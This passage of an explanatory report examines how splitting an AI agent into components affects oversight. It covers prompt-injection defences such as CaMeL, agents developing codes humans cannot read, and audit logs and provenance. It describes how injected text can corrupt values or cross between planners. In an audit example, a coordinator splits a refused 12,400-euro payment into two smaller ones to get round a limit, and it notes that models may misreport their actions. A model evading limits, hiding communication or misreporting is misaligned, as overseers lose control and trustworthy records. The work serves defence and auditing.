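The students with the more modular design were three times as likely to succeed but tended to understand it less well. Neither difference is secure. Tempero and colleagues report a probability of 0.038 that chance alone would produce such uneven success rates, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small groups, gives about 0.08 for the same counts. The corresponding probability for the difference in understanding is 0.07. The less modular design also had fewer classes to choose from, and students were asked only where things happened. Tempero and colleagues suggest that students struggled with the relationships between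 abstractions and that experienced developers might do better. The study still gives another example of people understanding code without being able to change it, since eight students pointed to the right code in the less modular design but failed to modify it.

In an experiment with brain-activity headsets, 35 developers each did ten comprehension tasks on code that was either in one method or spread over several. The recordings suggested that modular code took less mental effort, but developers spent longer on it and were not correct more often. *ARNI*, a thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that developers needed 34.11% less time for the undivided code and that their rate of correct comprehension was 33.65% higher. The effort readings should be treated with more caution than the times and answers, because the experiment was partly a test of a new way to calculate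 effort from brain signals. Splitting a method into several methods is a much weaker form of modularity than information hiding, because a reader has to jump between the pieces and may still need to read all of them.

### One intention in several places

A reader who studies a single module can also misunderstand it. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, videotaped six professional programmers adding a command to a small personnel database. The program had 15 routines and about 300 lines, and some of the programmers said its documentation was better than average. The new command had to restore a record the user had deleted earlier in the session. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

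One of them used the existing delete routine as a pattern for the new one. The delete routine had a line that added one to a counter, which the documentation described as the number of changes made to the database in that session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line. But the program used the counter only at the end of the session, to decide whether to save the database. Restoring a deleted record undoes a change, so the new routine should have subtracted one. With his version, the program would sometimes save a database that had not changed. He would have seen his mistake from the line that checks the counter, but it was in the main routine, which he was not looking at.

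The delete routine also set a record pointer to zero. In the documentation, zero meant "no such record", and one experienced programmer accepted that as the reason for the line. Its real purpose was to stop the next command from reusing the pointer as a shortcut in its search. Another programmer, very confused by the line, followed the variable forward through the code until he discovered what the line did.

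Letovsky and Soloway call such arrangements delocalized plans, because lines in distant parts of a program carry out one intention. They attribute the mistakes to people filling gaps with a plausible guess when checking looks laborious and the point seems minor. Delocalized plans can also hide duplication. Two routines in the database guarded against the same overflow, although one guard made the other unnecessary. Neither the program's author nor any of the readers noticed, because each guard looked sensible in its own routine. Letovsky and Soloway propose that the documentation state what each variable is for as well as what it contains, but they had not yet tested whether this helps.

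A think-aloud study of six people can show how a misreading happens but not how common it is. The habit behind it does seem to be common among experts, though. *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (Koenemann and Robertson, 1991) reports that expert programmers modifying a complex Pascal program read only the parts they considered relevant to the task. Modular design encourages this way of reading, which is safe as long as everything relevant is inside the module.

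The invoice assistant's double payment came from a delocalized plan, because paying each invoice once depends on both the Matcher and the Payer. Someone who reads the Matcher's instructions will find a check against double payment and may reasonably conclude that the company is safe. Those instructions don't mention that a payment takes a minute to reach the ledger, because that fact belongs to another component.

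### Faults that cross services

Large internet companies have for years built microservice systems, which resemble divided agents. Each system consists of many small programs that run separately and exchange messages over a network. For *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems* (2018), Zhou, Peng and colleagues interviewed 16 engineers from 12 companies about faults they had dealt with. The engineers described 22 faults, estimated the hours they had spent on each, and checked their estimates with colleagues and against company records.

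| Services involved in the fault | Number of faults | Average hours to find and repair |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 8 |
| Two | 2 | 20 |
| Three | 3 | 40 |
| More than three | 10 | 41 |

(The averages here follow from the times that Zhou and colleagues list for each fault. Their own summary has 9.5 hours for one service and 48 for more than three, which does not agree with the list.)

Ten of the 22 faults arose from how services interacted. In one, a service left information out of a request to another. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt this fault in a test system that sells train tickets. When a customer with VIP status cancels a ticket, the proof of login does not reach some services that need it, and the customer gets too small a refund. Someone who examined only the service that calculates refunds might find nothing wrong, because the fault is in what it receives.

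The engineers agreed that faults inside a single service also occur in undivided systems, whereas interaction faults of this kind are particular to microservices. The hours show that a clear boundary around each service does not confine the search to one service. *Understanding the Issues, Their Causes and Solutions in Microservices Systems* (2023) likewise concludes that debugging one service locally is insufficient, because it rarely captures the context of a whole request. The hours do not prove that division made repairs slower, because there was no undivided system for comparison, and a fault involving six services may be difficult in any design.

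Better records appear to help. Engineers who could see a diagram of each request's path through the services spent an average of 20 hours on interaction faults, compared with 35 for those who could search and chart the logs and 45 for those who read raw logs. The 20-hour average comes from only two faults, so the ranking is more believable than the numbers. Engineers also didn't always use the tools they had. For one fault, a team with request diagrams worked from raw logs and needed 48 hours. In *No Free Lunch* (2021), a survey of microservice practice, 28 of 51 respondents said they located faults from logs and 20 from monitoring tools. According to the survey, people usually have to combine information from several platforms by hand.

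These companies mostly divided their systems so that teams could develop and release each part independently, and some systems have more than a thousand services. A five-component agent is far easier to survey, but it can have the same kind of fault, in which a correct component acts on an incomplete message.

### Dividing by feature or by authority

Even a careful designer may have to choose between module boundaries that help readers and boundaries that limit authority. *Features and Object Capabilities* (Saghafi, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2012) compares two schools of program design. One makes each feature a module, where a feature is something a user would recognise, such as search or undo. The other follows the rule of least authority, which Saghafi and colleagues, like Miller and colleagues, see as closely related to Parnas's information hiding. Despite that relationship, the two schools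 can draw different boundaries.

Saghafi and colleagues see an awkward choice between having too many modules and giving modules too much authority. Their example is a set of tools for a programming language. The interpreter, which runs programs, needs the screen to carry out a print command and the network to open a connection. As a single feature, it always has access to both, although each part of it needs at most one. A strict designer would split it into a piece for each command. Every piece would then have the right authority, but whoever assembles the program would have to connect a very large number of pieces.

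Saghafi and colleagues examined a notepad program built from features to find out whether this matters in practice. The search feature only needs to read the text and highlight what it finds, but it received the entire text area, so it could also rewrite the text. They traced 200 cases of excess authority to handing over whole objects in this way, and another 373 to the tool that assembled the features, which merges their code in a way that exposes each feature's private data to the others. A different tool could prevent many of the 373. The count also depends on the researchers' own decisions about what each feature needed, and it covers only one program.

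Disputed invoices would present the same choice in the invoice assistant. To settle a dispute, the system has to read the supplier's complaint, look up the order, perhaps pay the difference, and reply. A single Disputes component would be easy to read because all the rules would be in one set of instructions, but it would hold all four powers, like the undivided agent in version one. If the developer leaves the work to the Reader, Matcher, Payer and Notifier, each keeps its narrow authority, but the rules for disputes end up in four or five places. The division that makes it easier to rule out components then also creates a delocalized plan.

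Saghafi and colleagues suggest keeping the feature as one large module, specifying how it must distribute authority among its parts, and using software to verify that it does. For the Disputes component, that would mean writing one readable description of the procedure and giving the powers to separate components underneath. The overseer would learn the intended procedure from the description and the possible actions from the components' permissions.

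### Agents arranged as a pipeline

Suppose a company has a team of agents that writes market reports. A planner lists the questions, a researcher collects material, a writer drafts the text and a reviewer checks it. This divides the work by processing step, which Parnas warned against.

His argument suggests that the trouble would appear in how the researcher's notes mark figures as confirmed or as coming from one doubtful source. The writer needs to understand these marks to phrase the claims, and the reviewer needs them to check the phrasing. If the developer changes what "confirmed" means, three sets of instructions have to change. Someone who wants to know why a report called a figure confirmed has to read all three, and may find that they differ.

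An information-hiding design would put that decision in one place, an evidence store that keeps each claim with its sources and applies a single rule for what counts as confirmed. The store could be ordinary code. The researcher would add material to it, and the writer and the reviewer would use it to look up what supports a claim. Like Line Storage, it would serve several steps in the process rather than being a step itself.

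Version two of the invoice assistant also follows the order of the work, but most of its components hide a decision too. Only the Reader handles the many layouts of suppliers' invoices, and only the Payer handles the bank's procedures. But no component is responsible for determining whether an invoice still needs paying. A developer could add one that records an invoice as "being paid" at the moment it approves the payment, and refuses any second request. This would prevent the double payment, and a person could confirm the rule by reading that one component.

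Several things weaken the case against pipelines. Four sets of instructions are far shorter than the programs for which Parnas thought flowcharts were no longer enough. He also notes that his two divisions could produce the same running program, since the difference lies in the versions that people read and edit. Components that match the steps may be more convenient for an investigator with a trace, who follows events in the order they happened. The experiments all used conventional programs, so applying their results to agents is an untested analogy.

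### What a reader can rely on

The analogy is weakest when a component is a language model. A programmer who uses CHAR(*r*, *w*, *c*) can ignore how Line Storage works because its specification defines what the function returns. If in doubt, the programmer can read the code, whose meaning the programming language determines. Information hiding is safe only if people can learn what they need to know about a module without reading its code.

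A model component has only an approximate specification. The Reader's instructions might name the four fields it must fill in, but they don't settle what it will return for an invoice that lists two accounts or an email that contains an injected command. The developer can add a rule for each case, but the model still has to interpret the rule, and Jing's repeated runs showed that a model can give different answers to the same request. Someone can learn from the instructions what the Reader is supposed to do, but to learn what it actually does they have to test it on many invoices, and the tests cover only the kinds of invoice that somebody thought to include.

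Documentation has a similar limit. The programmers in Letovsky and Soloway's study went wrong because nobody had written down the purpose of a line, though in principle they could have recovered it by tracing the variable, as one of them did. A model's instructions may state every purpose clearly in language an accounts clerk can follow, an advantage over Fortran code. But if the Reader chooses the wrong account, there is no code to trace from the instruction to the choice.

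Changes inside an AI component are also harder to notice. If a programmer changes how Line Storage packs its characters, CHAR should still return the same results, and an old test can confirm it. If a developer moves the Reader to a newer model, it may choose differently when an invoice lists two accounts. But its instructions and four fields stay the same, so an auditor who rereads them would find no sign of the change.

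## What an explicit interface between language-model components reveals and hides

An auditor cannot tell from the Reader's instructions what it will return for an unusual invoice, but can check what it did return. In version two of the invoice assistant, the Reader returns a record with four fields. How much the auditor learns from this record depends on how tightly the developer defined the fields and whether they cover everything important in the mail.

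### What a message definition can enforce

A developer can specify a message's fields, the type and allowed values of each field, and the conditions that must hold before and after the receiver acts on the message. For the Payer, the supplier might have to be one of the 500 on file and the amount no more than 10,000 euros. The ledger would have to show an open order for that amount before the payment and show the order as paid afterwards. Ordinary code can check all of this and reject any message that fails.

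These checks cannot establish that a value is true. If an invoice is for 1,480 euros and the Reader returns 1,840, the record is still well formed. Comparing the amount with the order would catch the error, but only because the ledger is a second source for the amount. A wrong invoice date would pass if the company had nothing to compare it with. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, shows a short program that uses a model to find Bob's address in an email and accepts only a valid email address as the answer, so an attacker's address would also pass.

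A free-text summary can include information that a typed record has no field for, but somebody has to read it, whereas software can compare ten thousand typed records. Suppose a supplier's email explains that the attached invoice replaces last week's, which contained a mistake. A summary could mention this, and a person who read it would know not to pay both. With typed records, the Payer receives two invoices and nobody downstream sees a reason to doubt either. The developer can add a field for "replaces invoice number", or a value that sends odd cases to a person, but has to anticipate the need.

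### How much fits in a message

It is possible to work out how much information each kind of message can hold. Suppose the Reader's record contains only a supplier, an amount and a date. With 500 suppliers, a million possible amounts (every cent up to 10,000 euros) and 365 dates, the number of bits it can carry is

$$\log_2 500 + \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 + \log_2 365 \approx 9.0 + 19.9 + 8.5 \approx 37.$$

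A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 200-word summary has about 1,200 characters. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, because a reader can guess much of each word from the preceding text, so the summary carries on the order of a thousand bits, about thirty times as much as the record. A sender that did not have to write ordinary English could fit several times more into the same length.

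The limit of 37 bits holds whatever the sender is trying to do. It is less than five characters of plain text, so no single record can contain a paragraph of instructions or a page of the ledger. The limit also covers information that nobody intended the messages to carry, even when they look acceptable. Each extra field raises the limit. A ten-digit account number, for example, would add 33 bits and let the Reader name an account the company has never seen. If the Payer looks up the account by supplier instead, the record doesn't need this field.

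The number of bits in a message doesn't measure how much damage it can do. The Matcher's choice between "match" and "no match" is a single bit, and it can release a payment. The limit also applies only to individual messages, so a thousand invoices can carry 37,000 bits in total. If the Reader can also write to a folder that other components read, the calculation omits that larger channel.

### A plan written as a program

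CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds a whole agent around restricted messages. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model has access to tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out a weakness in that design. Hostile text can still make the quarantined model return the wrong value, such as the wrong address for a confidential document. They therefore added a layer of ordinary code that keeps track of values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the system works:

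1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from a mail or a web page, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and asks for an answer in a set form.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, with labels for where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the contents.
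5. Before a tool call, a policy (a short function) examines the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

For the invoice assistant, such a program might look like this:

```
mail  = get_latest_invoice_mail()
inv   = ask_quarantined("Extract the invoice", mail, Invoice)
order = find_open_order(inv.supplier, inv.amount)
if order:
    pay(order.account_on_file, order.amount)
    send_mail(order.contact, "We have paid your invoice.")
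```

A person can read these six lines before they run. They allow at most one payment, to an account from the ledger, and one email with fixed text. A request in the invoice for a copy of the ledger cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before the interpreter opened the email. An ordinary agent can also show someone a plan, but it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, so it may depart from the plan after it is approved.

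The person still doesn't know which supplier the mail will name, or whether the ledger will show a matching order. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes injections that make the agent issue a call outside the plan from those that corrupt a value the plan uses. A fixed program prevents the first kind, but the company depends on its policies and on other sources, such as the ledger, to guard against the second.

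Software can also check the plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' system maps every state the program could reach and checks rules along every path. One rule is that an open security ticket must eventually be resolved or reach the response team. The system could check 22 of 28 policies written for CaMeL this way. The other six depend on facts available only when the program runs, such as who can open a shared file at that moment.

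A plan can pass the checks and still fail to do what the user asked. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 ordinary tasks with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, both their system and CaMeL allowed 22 such plans. A reviewer who checked only for rule violations would have approved them all.

### What a fixed plan costs

Agents that must commit to a plan complete fewer tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and similar designs reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison with a competing system, CaMeL, through an adapter.

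In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The drop seems to shrink as models get better at planning, although it doesn't strictly follow their order of ability.

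Most of the failures occurred because the model had to write the plan before it received any data. If a result requires an unexpected extra step, an ordinary agent can take it, while a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program. Well-formed replies also hid some errors. When a component could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a nearby machine or period, which the coordinating program then used as if it were correct.

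Some designs relax the separation so that the agent can complete tasks it would otherwise fail. Kolluri and colleagues note that Willison's original pattern lets the planner see an answer from the quarantined model if the answer is one of a fixed set of classes. With eight classes, the answer can carry at most three bits from the untrusted text to the planner. Microsoft's Fides system lets the planner open a variable and read all of it, but then restricts what the agent may do without approval.

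Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair to systems with fixed policies. A company would normally have a person approve every important action of an unprotected agent, whereas a protected agent needs approval only for actions that its policies cannot clear. On AgentDojo, even a basic version of such a system reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests a person would have received and assumed that the person would grant them, so the result does not measure the quality of the person's decisions.

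A plan can also grow too long to be much use to a reader. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see pop-ups, missing buttons or failed clicks, so the plan has to cover them in advance.

| Average plan | AgentDojo tasks | Computer-use tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
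| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

Foerster and colleagues point out that a person can inspect or approve such a plan before it runs. But about half of its steps are fallbacks that any given run will not use, and the reader cannot tell which half. An attacker who controls part of the screen can also mislead the model that reads it and so steer the run into a branch the plan already contains. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the protected agent completed 31 of 109 tasks with one attempt at each and 62 with five.

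*SPA* (2026) takes a stricter approach that may be easier to audit. It makes one planning call per request, and if the result is not a valid program in its fixed language, it stops without trying to repair it. Each request therefore leaves one plan to read.

### When one planner instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues study teams in which a coordinator running CaMeL can give a task to another agent that also runs CaMeL. If the coordinator writes the task in ordinary prose, the message may include text from an untrusted source, and the receiving planner treats the entire message as instructions from its user. The untrusted text can then change what the team does, even though each agent follows its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this can happen in any such team with at least one tool that returns untrusted results.

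Splitting each message into two parts solves this. One part is an instruction, which must not depend on the result of any tool. The other is a set of named variables, which the receiving agent's program can use but its planner cannot see. The interpreter enforces the division. In tests with 949 attacked tasks per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with split messages. Splitting messages lowered the success rate on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

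When a message between components keeps its instruction separate from its data, an overseer can trust the instruction more easily but may learn less from it. In one test, the messaging agent was instructed to send the provided content to the recipient, and both the content and the recipient's name were stored in variables. An overseer who reads only that instruction knows that no outside text has altered it, but knows almost nothing about what the agent is about to send.

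### Drexler's open agencies

CaMeL's plans are readable because Debenedetti and colleagues chose a programming language that people already use. Eric Drexler expects readable plans from divided systems more generally, because the components that write a plan have to pass it to those that judge it and act on it. A single agent could keep its plan internal. In Drexler's "open agency" model, some AI systems generate many proposals, others compare and criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while people guide the choice and monitor the results.

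Drexler concludes that downstream components must be able to interpret a plan as actions, and that people may be able to as well, "with caveats". He adds that plans are not internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it works), and that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The first claim is sound, since a component can't carry out a plan it can't interpret, but the claim about people needs separate support. A rule that rejects badly explained plans would provide some if the critics judge explanations by whether a person could follow them.

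Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had already objected in 2022 to Drexler's earlier proposal to divide AI into separate services. He wrote his objection as a dialogue with an imaginary Eric Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. In his view, if none of the services has the kind of intelligence that matters, they are irrelevant, and if one does, that service contains the whole problem of making a highly capable AI do what people intend.

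Drexler's model divides labour without dividing competence, and he says explicitly that arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles. He expects safety to come from the structure around them: independent critics, limited tasks, and the fact that most proposals are never used. He has also argued that collusion among highly capable systems is fragile under conditions that are natural to arrange.

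This answers Soares's first point but leaves much of the second unanswered. If the planner is far more capable than its reviewers, they can see the actions it proposes but not why it chose them. They might understand each line of a plan for a drug factory but miss a dangerous combination of steps that only an equally capable planner would recognise. Soares and Drexler thus disagree largely about whether reviewers can identify a bad plan from its text, and an explicit interface does not resolve that disagreement.

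### Readable by a model, unreadable by a person

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether messages that work between models stay readable to people. Two agents had to treat a fictional alien. One saw the symptoms and could act on them, while the other knew the remedies but could not see the alien. Each character they sent used one second of the round's time limit, which was 2,000 seconds in the relaxed setting and 150 in the tight one. In some runs, the agents could also discuss each round after it ended, with no limit on length. The experiment covered three models (GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7), with ten runs of 15 rounds in each setting.

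The agents wrote English when they had plenty of time, but when time was short and they could confer, they developed compact codes that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe as incomprehensible to humans. Average perplexity, which measures how poorly a model trained on English predicts a text, rose from 320 to 1,700. The increase shows that the messages moved further from ordinary English, but a patient person might still be able to decipher them. A new agent learned the code from earlier messages and the actions that followed, without seeing any of the discussions. Even weaker models that never invented a code could learn an existing one.

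In these runs, each component could interpret the messages it received, as Drexler's argument requires, but people could no longer follow them. However, agents with a large budget had no reason to abbreviate, and the codes did not develop without the discussions. Since the agents used those discussions to agree on what their abbreviations meant, an auditor with a log of the discussions might be able to decode the messages.

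Message limits are likely to create this pressure elsewhere, because they affect results. *TeamGym* (2026) gives each agent in a team part of the information needed for a decision. When its developers varied the limits on private notes, shared transcripts and messages in tests on legal documents, the message limit was most strongly related to success. A developer who limits what can pass through an interface but leaves the fields as free text therefore gives capable models a reason to write in shorthand. Fields with fixed values avoid this, because the developer has already decided what each value means.

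Training can move messages away from ordinary language as well. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer. They define the drift of a model π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where *x* is a prompt, *P*ᴴᴸ describes what people would write in reply, and *D*ᴷᴸ measures how poorly the model predicts it. They prove that this kind of training allows unlimited drift, because the text before the answer can change freely without lowering the reward. Training a model to imitate fixed examples does set a limit.

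Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift includes the answers as well as the text before them, so a model that is right where people are usually wrong has drifted even if every sentence is clear. The theorem therefore does not imply that capable models must become unreadable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it does not require the earlier text to change, and that they have not established how much drift practical training needs.

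Their proofs concern a single model's reasoning text, but agents rewarded only for their joint result have the same freedom in their messages. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents learned to communicate in human language, then drifted substantially from it when trained on a reward for the task alone.

### Components that exchange internal states

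Some developers have components communicate without text. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a KV cache, so that it can refer back to that token later. Normally, one component writes a message, and the next reads it from the beginning and computes its own numbers. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that if both components use the same model architecture, the first can hand over its cache instead, and the second continues as if it had done the earlier computation itself.

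*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system of this kind, and reports that it was more accurate, used fewer tokens and ran faster than teams that exchange text. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) lists many related designs, including some that combine internal states with text. According to *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), researchers evaluate these methods mainly by task performance and, in several cases, efficiency. A method could score well on both even if it gives an auditor nothing to read.

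*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that people can interpret text and any model can use it, but that one component has to write it and the next has to process it again. Passing a cache directly is harder when the components are built from different models, though some methods learn to translate one model's cache for another.

A cache is also far larger than any typed record. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for each token uses about a million bits per token. Much of that is redundant, but the cache reflects everything the sender has read, including what it would have left out of a report. The KVMARK paper describes a separate project, LCGuard, that alters caches before sending them to prevent others from recovering the sender's private inputs. If the Reader passed its cache to the coordinator, the coordinator would receive a trace of the whole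 mail, including any injected instruction that the four fields would have kept out.

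## Recording what crossed each boundary and tracing where it came from

A developer who wants audits to work will have components exchange messages rather than caches, and will keep a copy of every message. Even a complete set of messages may not be enough, because whoever investigates the January payment also has to persuade someone else, perhaps the supplier or a court, that the evidence is genuine.

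### What an audit must deliver

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here *s* is the action under examination, *c* is its context, and *ν* is the finding, either "complied" or "violated", for a stated rule. *r* is the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* is the record's protection against alteration. Each part depends on a different condition, and the invoice assistant's log could fail any of them even if it were otherwise good.

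| Condition | Auditor's question | How the invoice log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It has an entry for every payment, but no amounts or accounts |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The Payer refused to pay 12,400 euros, the coordinator then requested two payments of 6,200, and the log contains only those two |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | A clerk must approve any change of bank account, but the log has no field for approvals |
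| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Each entry names the Payer, but not the component that asked for the payment |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Anyone with access to the database can change an entry without leaving a sign |

The conditions overlap somewhat, since a log without amounts also leaves every rule about amounts unchecked. Failures of lifecycle coverage are easy to miss because nothing in the log looks wrong. Two payments of 6,200 euros are each under the Payer's limit of 10,000, and only a record of the refusal, which the log lacks, would show that the coordinator got round that limit. Nian and colleagues add that a log with no refusals is ambiguous, because either the Payer refused nothing or nobody recorded its refusals. They suggest that a system may need to mark explicitly when each phase of its work begins and ends.

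They also prove a small result about policy checkability. Let *π* be a rule, *F*(*π*) the fields needed to decide it, and *S*(*π*) the steps whose records could help. Let *R*(*s*) be the fields that the log *L* contains for step *s*. Then

$$\big(\exists f \in F(\pi)\ \ \forall s \in S(\pi):\ f \notin R(s)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(L) = \bot,$$

where ⊥ means that nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied. If no entry has a field for the clerk's approval, ten million entries settle the question no better than ten. Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, as it nearly follows from what "needed" means. But it has an awkward consequence for divided systems with strict interfaces, where the fields of the messages often become the fields of the log. A developer who leaves out "replaces invoice number" has also decided that nobody can later check a rule about replaced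 invoices.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which Kekatos and colleagues replayed agents' logs through a program that checks rules about sequences of actions. The logs rarely contained approvals and never timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action, and it flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Nian and colleagues made three sets of measurements, all with their own tools. In the first, they scanned the source code of six prominent open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tool functions that accept the model's input without checking it. They treat these findings as a sign that most projects are not ready for audits. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because a project could check its inputs badly and still log them well.

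The second set is more useful to a developer. Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks the call against rules and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile delay of 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so delay is a poor reason to leave records out. Aegis also stopped all 48 hand-picked attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

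The third set concerned cases where the logs are missing. Each agent's text carries a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with the key work out later which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, this method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, it scored only 21.5% to 24.5%, though other methods scored at most 4.2%. The method cannot recover an approval that nobody wrote down or show whether a payment broke a rule. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a single system from incident to verdict.

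### What a boundary adds

Aegis works at the boundary where a request leaves the model and ordinary code decides what to do with it. That code can record the exact request, who approved it, any refusal, each retry and the result. Shah and Kathrotia insist that this code must write the record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

A single agent has such a boundary too. Ordinary code can log every payment, search and email that version one makes. If an auditor only needs to know how much the company paid and to whom, the two versions can have equally good logs.

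The split adds a record of what happens between the tool calls. Suppose an invoice is for 1,480 euros and the company pays 1,840. In version one, the log contains the email and the payment, but no fixed record of what the agent took the amount to be. The agent may have misread the invoice, copied the figure wrongly, or taken it from another invoice. Any reasoning text it wrote might help, if accurate. In version two, the investigator can check the Reader's record. The Reader made the mistake if the record contains 1,840, while 1,480 means the error came later.

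The split also creates more connections to record. In version one, "the agent" is a complete answer to who requested a payment, though it explains very little. In version two, the request passes from the user through the coordinator to the Payer, and every handover needs an entry. Aegis records which component made the call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain of delegation. A developer who splits an agent and keeps a logging tool like this could end up with a log that attributes every payment to the Payer.

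What an auditor can learn also depends on when code writes the record. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software layer on which agents run) that records an intended action before carrying it out and adds the outcome afterwards. Suppose the Payer crashes after sending a payment request but before it hears from the bank. A log of completed calls would not show the request. Agent libOS keeps an entry with the outcome "unknown" and does not repeat the call after a restart unless it can establish what happened. The auditor therefore knows to check with the bank, and the company avoids another way of paying twice.

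### Following a payment back to its source

A log lists events in order, but provenance also needs links between them. The PROV standard, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, describes these links using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data, and an activity is a process that uses or produces data. An agent, in this standard, is any person or program responsible for an activity, so the accounts clerk counts as an agent too.

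For one invoice in version two, with the design in which the Matcher issues a single-use payment right, the record might contain these statements:

```
reading-17    used                mail-17
reading-17    wasAssociatedWith   Reader
record-17     wasGeneratedBy      reading-17
matching-17   used                record-17, order-882
matching-17   wasAssociatedWith   Matcher
right-17      wasGeneratedBy      matching-17
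paying-17     used                right-17
paying-17     wasAssociatedWith   Payer
payment-17    wasGeneratedBy      paying-17
```

An investigator starts at `payment-17`, finds the activity that generated it, looks up what that activity used, and repeats this until they reach data from outside, which here is one email and one ledger entry. They can also follow the links forward from a false invoice to find every payment it may have affected.

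PROV predates language-model agents and has no categories for their parts, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds some. It treats an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, and each tool use or model call as an activity. The prompt and the response are entities, and the record also includes the model's name, provider and settings. When a tool depends on a model's answer, a `wasInformedBy` link connects the two activities. Developers add one line of code to each tool function and wrap the model in a small piece of software. These additions then record most of this information automatically.

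Souza and colleagues demonstrated the system on an imitation of a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. As the printer finishes each layer, a physics model predicts the results of several settings for the next one, and an agent running GPT-4o chooses among them. The demonstration shows how the recorded links can be used to answer five example queries, such as which prompt and response led to a surprising choice, and where faulty data came from and spread to. Souza and colleagues did not test whether people found faults faster or more often, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished.

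The lineage of a choice can grow quickly in their printer, because the agent's choice for each layer uses its choice for the layer before. The full lineage of the thousandth choice includes all 999 earlier ones and the sensor data behind them. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* that provenance data become difficult to analyse at scale and soon exceed what a language model can take in at once. They have a model translate a person's question into a database query, so the model does not need to read the records.

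### Forty possible sources or two

A `used` link is easy to record for a program that adds two numbers, but a language model computes its output from everything in its context, so any item there could have affected the result. Suppose that after a morning's work, version one has 25 emails, 12 ledger results and 3 messages from the bank in its context when it pays an invoice. The log can show that all 40 items were present, but not which ones affected the payment. A line in the third email might have changed how the agent handled the twenty-fifth, so a cautious provenance record needs 40 `used` links.

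In version two, each payment traces back to one email and one ledger entry, so an investigator looking at ten payments has 20 links to check instead of 400. This reduction is probably the most important way the split helps with tracing, but it depends on several assumptions.

The Reader has to start each email with an empty context. If it handles the whole morning's mail in one conversation, any of the earlier emails could have affected `record-17`.

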